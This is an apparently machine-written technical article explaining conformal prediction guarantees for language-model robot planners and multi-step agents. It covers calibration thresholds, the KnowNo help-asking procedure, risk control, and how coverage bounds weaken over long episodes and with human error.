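# Conformal guarantees for language-model planners and multi-step agents

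## What conformal prediction promises, and what changes when a model acts in steps

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching an error rate to the output of a predictive model. It returns a set of candidate answers instead of one, and the set contains the correct answer with a probability the user picks in advance, say 85%. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. Much of its appeal is that the guarantee holds at any sample size, even if the model is right only 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. The method needs only some labelled examples of the same kind as the future cases.

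Conformal prediction is a natural fit for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Many now also work as agents, which choose an action, such as running a program or sending an email, receive the result and choose again. Each decision is a step, and an episode is one complete run of an agent on one task, from the request to the last action. The basic theory of conformal prediction concerns single predictions, and extending it to episodes takes some care.

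### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which keeps calibration data separate from training data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the recipe for any model. For example, suppose an office assistant built on a language model must pick one of five actions for each request.

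1. The developer collects n past requests that played no part in training, and a person marks the correct action for each. Let n be 400.
2. Each correct action gets a nonconformity score, a number that is high when the model gives a candidate little support. One minus the model's probability for that action will do.
3. The developer sorts the 400 scores and reads off a threshold. For an error target α, the threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a 15% target, 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the threshold is the 341st smallest score.
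4. For a new request, the prediction set consists of every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the 341st score is 0.78. The set then includes every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.22. If the five actions for a request get 0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, the set contains the first two, and if one action gets 0.93, the set contains only that action. The designer must decide separately what to do with a set of two. The obvious choice is deferral, which means handing the decision to a person, as robot planners that ask for help do.

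Coverage means that the prediction set contains the correct answer, and miscoverage means that it doesn't. The procedure keeps the probability of miscoverage at or below α for any scoring function. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random samples of the possible answers, large enough to reach the target coverage but useless. So coverage alone is not evidence that a model is good. The size of the sets reveals a bad model, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the choice of score the most important decision in the procedure.

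### The rank argument

The proof is short enough to give in full. Put the new request together with the 400 old ones and imagine that somebody reveals its correct action as well. There are now 401 scores. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the sorted order, so the chance that it falls at or below the 341st calibration score is 341/401, or 85.04%. And the correct action is in the prediction set exactly when its score is at or below that threshold. (Ties complicate the count slightly; a little random noise on the scores removes them.)

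The n+1 comes from the same count. Taking 85% of 400 would set the threshold at the 340th score, which guarantees coverage of only 340/401, or 84.8%, just short of the target. With n+1, coverage meets the target and, if no scores are tied, exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1).

The argument depends on the claim "equally likely to take any of the 401 places", which exchangeability justifies. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but the proof doesn't need independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck depend on each other (an ace dealt first makes an ace second less likely), yet they are exchangeable because every order of the same cards is equally probable. This distinction matters for agents because dependence between their steps is not quite what undermines the guarantee.

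### Two averages inside one guarantee

The 85% guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected and the new cases that might arrive. The actual rate can be lower for a particular calibration set or for some kinds of cases.

Take the calibration sets. Read literally, the marginal figure describes somebody who gathers 400 fresh cases for every new request. Nobody works like that. A developer calibrates once and uses the threshold for thousands of requests, and the coverage of that one threshold is partly luck: one draw of 400 cases may give 83% for as long as the system runs, another 87%. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how large the luck can be. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution (here exchangeability alone is not enough) and the scores have no ties,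 the coverage of the threshold in hand follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. The dataset-conditional guarantee follows from it. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set,

coverage ≥ the δ-quantile of Beta(n+1−l, l), where l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋ (rounded down).

In the example l is 60, and the 1% quantile of Beta(341, 60) is just under 81%. So a developer who follows the unadjusted recipe can be 99% sure of only about 81% coverage, not 85%. To be 99% sure of 85%, the developer has to calibrate at a stricter error level, about 11%, which moves the threshold from the 341st score to the 357th. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) makes this adjustment with 400 cases and δ = 0.01. Vovk also gives a cruder bound, simple enough for a pocket calculator, that allows for an extra error of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Here that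 is 7.6 percentage points, so the developer would have to calibrate at 7.4%, which makes the prediction sets larger. Coverage varies less with more data. Angelopoulos and Bates find that with 1,000 cases and a 10% error target, it typically falls between 88% and 92%.

Conformal prediction is close to the oldest method available, which is to count a system's errors on held-out cases and put a confidence bound on the error rate. Vovk notes the similarity and shows that the two bounds have nearly the same form. The practical difference is that a held-out test puts a bound on whatever error rate the system has, while calibration adjusts a threshold until the rate meets a target.

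The marginal guarantee is also an average over new cases. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the prediction sets always cover group A and never cover group B, coverage is still 90%. If group B were the requests that delete files, every error could fall on those requests without violating the guarantee.

Vovk proves that no method can usefully guarantee coverage for each individual input without further assumptions. When inputs are so varied that no exact input has a positive chance of recurring, a method with this guarantee at error level ε for every possible distribution would return sets that contain, on average, at least a fraction 1−ε of all possible labels. A developer can instead fix categories in advance and calibrate within each, for example to get 85% coverage for deletions and 85% for everything else. The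 threshold for deletions then depends only on the labelled deletions, and there may be few of those.

### Controlling a loss instead of a miss

Often a miss is too blunt a measure of error. An assistant that overlooks one relevant document out of fifty has done better than one that overlooks forty. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to graded losses. Let λ be a setting for caution, such as the threshold on the nonconformity score, and let Lᵢ(λ), a number no higher than 1, be the loss on calibration case i. Conformal risk control picks the smallest λ for which

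(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The extra 1 in the numerator stands in for the new case's unknown loss, which can be at most 1. If we knew that loss, we could find the smallest λ at which the average of all n+1 losses is at most α. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss at that λ would be at most α. Using 1 instead of the unknown loss can only move λ towards more caution, which never raises the loss, so the bound still holds.

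When the loss is 1 for miscoverage and 0 otherwise, this is the same as the quantile rule. In the example, the number of misses plus one can be at most 401 × 0.15 = 60.15. This allows 59 misses among the 400 cases, so the threshold is the 341st score.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 images for calibration and a target of 10% for the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the target, but given that spread, a large share of the individual splits must have exceeded it, which the guarantee allows because it too is marginal.

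The guarantee depends on the condition that more caution never raises the loss. Without it, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss for which the same rule gives an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. A classifier usually meets the condition, because a larger set misses less. The condition is less safe to assume for an agent. If a strict threshold makes an assistant stop and ask halfway through moving a folder, it may leave things worse than if it had carried on. Replacing each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one restores the guarantee, but makes the rule very conservative when the loss is far from monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps, showing that monotone losses give the choice of λ a formal stability property and that this property gives the bound. The bound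 therefore also holds when stability is achieved in some other way.

The guarantee also requires that the most cautious setting always meet the target. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) tightens the rule but keeps this assumption along with the others. For an agent, the most cautious setting is usually "do nothing" or "ask a person", and whether the loss is low enough in that setting depends on the task and the person.

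### The smallest usable calibration set

Because of the correction for the unseen case, an error target below 1/(n+1) yields no usable threshold when there are n calibration cases. With 400 cases and a target error rate of 0.2%, the quantile rule calls for the ⌈401 × 0.998⌉-th score, which is the 401st, but there are only 400. The threshold is then infinite, and the prediction set contains every candidate. Conformal risk control has the same limit. Even if every calibration loss is zero, the left side of its rule equals 1/401, or about 0.25%, which is above the target, so no setting qualifies and λ falls back to its most cautious value. The guarantee still formally holds, since a set of all candidates can't miss, but an assistant that defers on every request is useless to its owner.

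A dataset-conditional guarantee needs still more calibration data. Even with the threshold at the largest calibration score, the formula above requires (1−α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives the following minimum calibration set sizes.

| Error target | Smallest n, marginal guarantee | Smallest n, dataset-conditional at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 46,050 |

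At these bare minimums, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, so one mislabelled case can determine it. The bottom rows matter for agents because a developer worried about long episodes will want a very low error rate for each step, and labelled steps cost money.

### Claims, answers, steps and episodes

So far a "case" has been a request with one correct action. For language models the case can be any of four units:

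- a claim, meaning one factual statement inside a longer text;
- an answer, the model's complete response to one prompt;
- a step;
- an episode.

A guarantee for one of these does not automatically extend to a larger one. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) point out that coverage for each token, the word fragment from which a model builds its text, does not guarantee that the whole sequence is correct. Their method scores claims separately and deletes the doubtful ones, but the event it calibrates is that everything left in the answer is correct.

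The choice of unit also determines what must be exchangeable, and steps within an episode are not exchangeable. Consider an agent that frees up disk space by listing the folders, marking the old ones and deletes what it marked. The model's input at the deletion step depends on what it did at the marking step, and a wrong mark leads to a deletion step that would never have arisen in a correct run. Exchangeable items can depend on each other, as dealt cards do, but their order must not matter. Here it does, because a record with the deletion and the listing swapped would describe something that could not have happened. Ren and colleagues say they don't apply the standard method step by step because a robot's action at one step changes the distribution of situations it meets later. The threshold also affects later steps, since a stricter one brings in a person more often and the person's choices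 change what comes next.

So 400 logged steps may be worth much less than 400 cases. If they come from 20 episodes of 20 steps each, the log holds only 20 units that one could plausibly treat as exchangeable, provided the tasks come from one source and the agent stays the same. With 20 units, the lowest possible target is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Treating each step as a unit would seem to allow a target of 1/401, or about 0.25%.

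Agents are also taking on longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the 50% time horizons of frontier models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human expert time, at which it should succeed half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time of these horizons at four months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that a tenfold rise in human time can mean a small or a large rise in difficulty, depending on the starting length.

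Calibrated confidence scores for each step of a long episode are compatible with almost any success rate for the whole episode. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step example. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, each step succeeds half the time, and so does the episode. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, each step still succeeds half the time, but the episode never does. A confidence score of one half for each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases. A developer with a sound guarantee for every step, or for every claim, therefore still has to find out whether those guarantees together bound harmful outcomes over the whole episode, and under what assumptions.

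## Calibrating a planner that asks for help at one decision

A conformal guarantee is easiest to attach to a single decision by an agent, because no earlier step can change the situation the agent faces. Ren and colleagues, at Princeton and Google DeepMind, developed a procedure called KnowNo for doing this with robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The later planners described below build on it. KnowNo also has a multi-step version, but this section covers only the single decision.

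Their opening example is a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction is ambiguous, and the wrong guess could start a fire. The robot should ask which bowl to use, but it shouldn't ask about everything.

### From an instruction to a question

KnowNo gives a language model a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. The description comes from an object detector or, in some tests, a perfect list of objects. The model writes four different next actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and puts a letter in front of each. It then prompts the same model to name the correct option with a single letter, and reads off the probability of each letter as the next token.

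The remaining steps follow split conformal prediction. The nonconformity score is one minus the letter's probability, and the calibration set is 400 scenes for which a person marked the right option, which took about an hour and a half. If the prediction set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot shows the set to a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if that option is missing. If the right option is "not listed" and it is in the set, the person supplies the action.

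This example of one decision uses invented numbers. The threshold is the 357th smallest of the 400 scores, as in the earlier example with a 15% target and 99% confidence. If that score is 0.90, an option needs a probability of at least 0.10 to enter the set.

| Option | Probability | Nonconformity score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.52 | 0.48 | yes |
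| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.27 | 0.73 | yes |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.08 | 0.92 | no |
| Put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |
| An option not listed here | 0.08 | 0.92 | no |

The robot asks which bowl to heat. If the instruction had named the plastic bowl and the first option had received 0.93, no other option could have reached 0.10, and the robot would have gone ahead. If the first option had received 0.86 and the second 0.11, the robot would still have asked, even though the first scored much higher.

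Scoring letters avoids two problems with using the probability a language model gives to a whole sentence. That probability is a product with one factor per token, so long sentences get low scores regardless of merit. Paraphrases also split the probability between them, as with "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it". With letters, every option is one token long, and the first prompt already includes an instruction to generate options that differ in meaning.

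Ren and colleagues compared letter probabilities with sentence probabilities in simulation, again at a 15% error target. On tasks whose options had similar lengths, the robot asked for help 18% of the time with letters and 32% with sentences. On tasks whose options varied most in length, it asked 79% of the time with letters and 100% with sentences. Correcting the sentence probabilities for length made no real difference, which suggests that the multiple-choice format also produces better confidence scores. Conformal calibration maintains coverage with either kind of score, so the benefit of using letters is that the robot asks for help less often.

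### Why coverage becomes plan success

The conformal guarantee is about whether the set contains the right option, but a robot's owner cares whether the robot chooses the right action. If we assume for now that the person it asks for help always answers correctly, there are only a few cases to check.

The plan succeeds exactly when the prediction set contains the right option. If that is the only option in the set, the robot carries it out, and if there are others, the robot asks and the person picks the right one. If the set lacks the right option, the robot either carries out a wrong action or asks a question with no right answer and has to stop. The probability of success therefore equals the probability that the set contains the right option. With a dataset-conditional threshold at error level ε and confidence 1−δ, the robot and its helper choose correctly in at least a fraction 1−ε of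 new scenes, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set.

Even a useless model can satisfy a conformal guarantee, in this case by asking for help every time. The guarantee applies to the robot and the person together, and the help rate measures how often the robot relies on the person.

The proof also counts two very different outcomes as failures, and the 15% allowance doesn't distinguish between them. The robot may stop because the person rejects all its suggestions, which wastes some time, or it may put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking, which is worse.

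### The experiments of 2023

Most of the tests used PaLM-2L, a Google language model from that year, so the help rates are not estimates for current models.

In the simulated tests, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table, following instructions that were deliberately vague about names ("receptacle" for a bowl), quantities ("a few blocks") or directions ("next to"). With a 15% error target and 200 trials for each kind of vagueness, KnowNo's success rate stayed closer to 85% overall than any baseline's. One baseline, which asked the model to list every option that might be correct, succeeded in only 35% of the trials with vague directions. Asking the model whether it was "certain" or "uncertain" worked well at some success levels, but that method gives the user no way to choose the level.

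In the second single-step test, a mobile robot fetched drinks, filled drawers and sorted rubbish in an office kitchen. Plan success means the robot ended up with the right action, and task success means it also physically completed that action. The uncalibrated baseline, Simple Set, adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a cut-off. Ren and colleagues chose the cut-off so that Simple Set and the calibrated method had the same plan success in simulation, so the fair comparison is their help rate.

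| Planner | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, PaLM-2L | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Simple Set, PaLM-2L | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Never asks, PaLM-2L | 0.62 | 0.51 | – | 0 |
| KnowNo, PaLM-2L with instruction tuning | 0.86 | not run | 1.86 | 0.67 |
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | not run | 2.50 | 0.86 |

The target was 0.85, but the robot completed only 76% of its tasks. The theorem covers only the choice of action and assumes the robot can carry it out, so this result doesn't contradict it. In the kitchen, the arm carried out the chosen action about 86% of the time. Multiplying that by the plan success rate of 0.87 gives about 0.75, close to the observed 76%. If execution failures are independent of planning failures, completing 85% of tasks requires a plan success rate of 0.85/0.86, or 98.8%. Four hundred calibration cases are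 only just enough to guarantee that rate. The threshold would have to be the highest calibration score, and the robot would ask for help far more often.

In this format, GPT-3.5 was markedly biased towards the letters D and E and against A and B. It still met the target because its scores for correct options were also low in the calibration set, which made the threshold more permissive. The prediction sets therefore grew, and the robot asked for help in 86% of cases.

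### Errors when the robot does not ask

A robot can succeed 85% of the time overall but much less often when it acts without help. If the overall error rate is ε and the help rate is h, up to ε/(1−h) of the unassisted actions can be wrong. In the kitchen test, 13% of plans failed and the robot acted alone in 33% of cases. If all the failures occurred in those cases, 39% of its unassisted actions were wrong.

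Actual results can be close to the worst case. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) ran KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, on 200 kitchen tasks with added safety hazards. Coverage was 84.5%, almost exactly the 85% target. But KnowNo asked for help in 77.5% of cases, and when it didn't ask, its choice was wrong or overconfident 35.3% of the time. The 85% guarantee does not mean that the robot is 85% likely to be right when it acts without asking. Developers should also report the share of unassisted actions that are wrong, which is easy to measure on held-out cases, alongside coverage.

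### Where the options come from

The fifth option, "not listed", lets KnowNo handle cases where none of the four proposals is right. "Not listed" is then the correct label and has a nonconformity score like any other. The threshold therefore accounts for these cases, as long as they are about as common in use as they were in calibration.

The right option can also be beyond the robot's abilities. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, criticise KnowNo for assuming that the robot can carry out any plan it selects. Their system starts from what the robot can do. It draws ten sample movements from the robot's control policy, predicts the result of each with a learned simulator, and has a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) describe the results. After merging duplicates, the system offers the descriptions as options, along with "none of the above".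 The robot acts if the prediction set contains one movement and asks a question if it contains several options. If the set contains only "none of the above", a person takes over the controls, and the robot trains on the correction.

The calibrated event now includes the robot's physical competence, which the kitchen test left out. But the guarantee also requires the descriptions to accurately represent what the movements would do, so an error in the learned simulator can cause failures despite the guarantee, as a clumsy arm did in the kitchen test.

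A designer must also decide what counts as coverage when several options are acceptable. For "bring me a soda", a Coke and a Sprite may both be acceptable. Ren and colleagues score such a case by the acceptable option with the highest probability, so the set only has to contain one of them. Yuan and colleagues use the acceptable option with the lowest probability, so the set has to contain them all and the robot asks about each plausible meaning. The robot then asks more questions, but it is less likely to succeed only because the set happened to include the meaning the person intended. In one KnowNo trial, the instruction was to put the soda in "the drawer", and there were two drawers. The set contained only the top drawer, which was the one the person meant, so the trial counted as a success, but Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the model's bias towards top drawers.

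Liang and colleagues also tried calibrating over every possible combination of valid options, but the resulting sets were so conservative that the researchers returned to the simpler method.

### Scoring without token probabilities

KnowNo needs the probability of each letter, which many commercial models don't provide. This can affect which model a developer uses. Yuan and colleagues use Gemini 3 Flash to describe their predicted outcomes but Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge them, because the older model's interface provides the token scores they wanted for comparison experiments.

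The guarantee holds for any score, so it doesn't require token probabilities. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) sort the available scores into four families: token probabilities, confidence levels the model states in words, agreement in meaning among repeated answers, and readings of the model's internal workings. A developer with only a commercial interface can't read the internals, so the remaining alternatives to token probabilities are stated confidence and repeated sampling.

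Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times and scoring each option by its share of the answers. Ren and colleagues tried this in an uncalibrated baseline, with 20 varied prompts per decision. It performed well at moderate success levels but used 20 times as much computation. In some scenes, the correct option never appeared in the 20 answers. In a conformal version, each such case would get the worst possible nonconformity score. If the calibration set contained more of these cases than the error target allows, the threshold would be at its maximum and every prediction set would include every option. Shares out of 20 also produce many ties, which make the sets larger than necessary.

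Prompting the model for its confidence takes less computation. Shorinwa and colleagues warn that stated confidence is generally miscalibrated and tends towards overconfidence. Conformal prediction corrects for this on average, but if the stated confidence is 95% for every answer, no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

So the way to improve the planner is to get better scores before calibration. Yuan and colleagues do this by splitting the question in two. The model first lists what the user might have meant, with a probability for each meaning. It then rates every option under each meaning, and the program adds up the ratings, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the instruction is "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all the sampled movements go to the right-hand hole. A model asked the whole question at once tends to pick that hole with near certainty.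 Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the model splits the question and gives 0.9 to a right-handed user and 0.1 to a left-handed one. It rates "none of the above" at 0.02 if the user is right-handed and 0.95 if the user is left-handed. The total for "none of the above" is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.11. With the threshold from the microwave example, that is just enough to make the robot ask.

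In their tests, the planner reached its 85% coverage target with this score and asked fewer questions than it did with plain stated confidence. Letting the model reason step by step before stating its confidence did worse, because the model found almost everything ambiguous and often asked nearly 100% of the time. The evidence for coverage is thin. With 40 test cases, a measured rate of 85% has a standard error of nearly six percentage points. With 80 calibration cases and an unadjusted threshold, a developer could be 99% sure only that coverage was at least about 75%.

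### Asking less often

A robot that asks for help in two cases out of three is not very useful, so most work since KnowNo has tried to lower that rate at a fixed target. Shrinking the prediction sets lowers the help rate only when more of them end up with a single option. In the kitchen test, instruction tuning cut the average set from 2.22 options to 1.86 but left the help rate at 0.67, because most of the sets it shortened still had more than one option.

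Liang and colleagues changed what the model reads before it scores the letters. They built a library of 400 tasks. For each task, a person marked the valid options, and the model then explained why they were valid. When given a new task, the program retrieves the three most similar entries, and the model reasons about its options in the same way before choosing a letter. Calibration then proceeds as in KnowNo. They also tested a "direct" version, in which the model writes down the set of options it considers valid, without a conformal threshold.

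The table shows their GPT-4 Turbo results on the 200 tasks with safety hazards. The calibrated methods had a target of 85%. Over-asking is the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot asked for help.

| Method | Success | Help rate | Over-asking | Wrong when acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning, calibrated | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
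| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The reasoning step removed most of the needless questions. But the direct version, which has no conformal guarantee, did better still, with a success rate nine points higher and only a few more questions. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and a guarantee. That seems too favorable to conformal prediction here, because the direct version can also be given a guarantee. It got 193 of 200 tasks right, and an ordinary binomial confidence bound on that count gives 99% confidence in a success rate of at least 92%, provided the tasks are independent draws from the intended use and nobody tuned the method on them. This is the old held-out test that Vovk compared with conformal prediction, and it would certify the direct planner at a higher level than the calibrated planner's target. However, the direct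 planner has no threshold to tighten if an application needs more than 92%.

Fine-tuning the model, or training it further on examples of the task, can also lower the help rate. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) adds a penalty to the usual training objective when the prediction set contains both the correct action and a rival. The penalty grows with the amount by which the rival's probability exceeds the cut-off. When the correct action is missing from the set, the penalty is close to zero and the usual objective dominates, so the model learns to favour the correct action before it learns to exclude rivals. The program recomputes the cut-off at intervals as the model changes.

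The experiments used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on many-step missions in a simulated grid world. The help rate is the share of steps at which the model asks a question. Before fine-tuning, the model had to ask at every step. At a 95% target, ordinary fine-tuning cut the help rate to 12.7%, and adding the penalty cut it to 9.7%. The corresponding rates were 3.7% and 1.0% at an 85% target, and 14.4% and 13.3% at a 96% target. Most of the improvement therefore came from teaching the model the task, and the penalty gave the largest proportional reduction at the loosest target.

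Some kinds of help also take less effort than others. Answering "left or right?" is quicker and easier than steering a robot arm by hand. Yuan and colleagues count a question as one step of intervention and measure total intervention as a share of the run. When their calibrated robot moved cups, people intervened for 6% of the run, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will and 16% when disagreement among several copies of the control policy triggered the request. On a harder task, inserting a block, the difference between the calibrated robot and the watching person was much smaller (5% against 6%).

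### When the person or the description is wrong

Everything so far has relied on a person who answers correctly. Ren and colleagues state this as an assumption, build it into their experiments and leave human error to future work. Its effect on the guarantee is easy to bound. If the robot asks in a share h of cases and the person gets a share r of the answers wrong, success is at least

1 − ε − h·r.

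If the person gives a wrong answer one time in twenty, the kitchen robot's guarantee falls from 85% to just under 82% at its help rate of 0.67. With GPT-3.5, which has a help rate of 0.86, the guarantee falls by more than four points. A weaker model meets the target by asking for help more often, so the person's mistakes lower its guarantee more.

The formula shows why more caution may not help. Tightening ε from 15% to 10% gains five points, but the robot asks for help more often. If the person gets one answer in five wrong, a 25-point rise in the help rate cancels the gain. r is also unlikely to stay fixed, since someone who has approved forty obvious suggestions in a row may well approve the next without reading it. Conformal risk control would not automatically fix this, because it requires that a more cautious setting never raise the loss.

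The content of the questions matters as well as their number. On 200 scenes that Liang and colleagues assembled for their safety hazards, KnowNo's prediction set included a potentially unsafe option 64% of the time, leaving the person to notice the hazard and avoid choosing it. KnowNo also rewords the set as a natural question, such as "Do you like peanut butter or not?" If the rewording drops an option, the person never sees it and the proof no longer applies.

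A developer can measure r instead of assuming it is zero by asking real questions of the people who will answer the robot in use, as often as the robot will ask them. The accuracy of the measurement depends on how realistic the test is, because people who know they are being tested may pay more attention than usual.

The other assumption concerns the text description of the scene. If the detector misses the metal bowl, the model receives a description with only one bowl, and the instruction appears unambiguous. The guarantee covers such errors if the calibration descriptions came from the same detector and the person chose the correct label by looking at the real counter, because the errors then raise some of the calibration scores and the threshold accounts for them. If the descriptions came from a perfect list of objects, the guarantee holds only for a robot that detects objects perfectly.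 Leaving out difficult scenes has a similar effect. In a test with toy food, the detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues changed the mix of scenes to keep such items from appearing together. Their reported success rate applies to that mix, and a kitchen where the peanut butter stands next to the meat would need its own calibration.

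## Calibrating a whole plan with one threshold

A robot that sorts three items on a table makes three decisions, and each one changes the table it sees next. Steps within an episode are not exchangeable, so the procedure for single decisions can't use them as calibration examples. Ren and colleagues developed a multi-step version of KnowNo alongside the single-step one. It uses sequence-level calibration, which gives each whole calibration plan one nonconformity score and applies the resulting threshold at every step of every new episode.

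### Scoring a plan by its worst step

Calibration starts with a sample of complete tasks. At each step, the model gives its confidence in every option, and a person marks the correct action. The task then continues as if the agent had taken the correct action, even if the model had more confidence in a wrong one.

A plan's score is one minus the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct action at any step. Here are three calibration runs, with invented numbers, for the agent that frees up disk space.

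| Run | List the folders | Mark the old ones | Delete the marked ones | Plan's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The rest is ordinary split conformal prediction. With 400 runs, a 15% error target and 99% confidence, the threshold is the 357th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, an action needs a confidence of at least 0.20 to enter the prediction set at any step. The correct action meets this requirement at every step of runs A and B, but not at the marking step of run C.

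Exchangeability now has to hold only between tasks, and steps within a task can depend on each other in any way. The required number of cases doesn't grow with the length of the plan, because each plan counts as one case. Multi-step plans do take longer to label. Ren and colleagues report about four hours for 400 multi-step examples, against an hour and a half for single decisions. For tasks of three steps, four hours works out to 12 seconds per step. At that pace, labelling 400 plans of 40 steps would take about 53 hours.

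### Building the set one step at a time

Strictly speaking, the threshold defines a set of complete plans, namely every sequence of actions whose lowest confidence is at least 0.20. The guarantee is that this set contains the correct plan. An agent can't write the set down at the start, because it hasn't seen the later steps yet, but it doesn't need to. Let fₜ(yₜ) be the model's confidence in action yₜ at step t, and let q be the threshold. Then these four statements are equivalent:

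- the plan (y₁, …, y_T) is in the full set;
- the smallest of f₁(y₁), …, f_T(y_T) is at least 1 − q;
- every one of f₁(y₁), …, f_T(y_T) is at least 1 − q;
- at each step t, the action yₜ is in that step's prediction set.

The proof relies only on the fact that the smallest number in a list is at least 1 − q exactly when all of them are. It would fail for a score that used the average confidence, because confident later actions could make up for a low-confidence first action, and the agent would have to know about those later actions before deciding on the first.

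Ren and colleagues also claim that the sets have the smallest possible average size if the model's confidence equals the true conditional probability. That condition makes sense for a single decision. For a plan, the worst-step confidence would have to equal the probability of the whole plan, and usually it can't. Suppose there are two independent steps, each with two equally likely answers. Each of the four possible plans then has a true probability of 1/4 but a worst-step confidence of 1/2. The coverage guarantee still holds for plans, but the claim about minimal set size holds only when at most one step is uncertain.

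### Up to the first miss

The equivalence above applies to situations that arise in a correct run, but a real agent faces situations produced by its own actions. Each new task has a hypothetical reference run that starts in the same situation as the real episode and in which every action is correct, as in the calibration runs. As long as the prediction set contains the correct action, the agent either takes that action or gets it from the person, so the episode matches the reference run until the first miss, if there is one. An episode therefore contains a miss exactly when its reference run does, and calibration bounds the probability that the reference run contains one.

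The argument also shows that the reference run is the same for every threshold, provided that the person always gives the marked answer and that asking doesn't change the model's later inputs. If the agent adds each question and answer to its prompt and the calibration runs contained no such exchanges, the model's input will differ from the calibration data even if every step so far has been correct.

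If the person doesn't stop the robot after a miss, it carries out a wrong action and continues into situations that the calibration runs never included. Suppose the disk-clearing agent marks a folder of current work as old. At the next step, the model may well give "delete the marked folders" a confidence of 0.95, because that is nearly always the correct next action. The agent then deletes the folder without asking.

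A 10% target means at most one episode in ten contains a miss. It doesn't limit the number of wrong actions in that episode or the harm they do. With independent steps, the first miss in a 40-step plan is about equally likely to fall at any step, so on average half the plan remains after it. The bound can also understate the success rate, since an agent can sometimes undo a wrong action.

A person's wrong answer also makes the episode depart from the reference run. If the agent asks m questions per episode on average and the person gets a share r of them wrong, the probability of success is at least 1 − ε − m·r. In a long episode m can exceed one, so even a careful person may lower the guarantee more than the model's errors do. With four questions per episode and one wrong answer in twenty, a 90% guarantee falls to 70%.

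### The price of length

A longer plan has more steps where the correct action could get low confidence. If misses at different steps are independent, keeping the chance of any miss in a T-step plan at ε allows a miss rate of 1 − (1−ε)^(1/T) per step. The table shows this rate for ε = 10%. The last column is based on a hypothetical model that gives the correct action a confidence below c in a fraction c/3 of steps.

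| Steps | Allowed miss rate per step | Confidence needed to enter the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 3.45% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.05% | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.26% | 0.008 |
| 200 | 0.05% | 0.002 |

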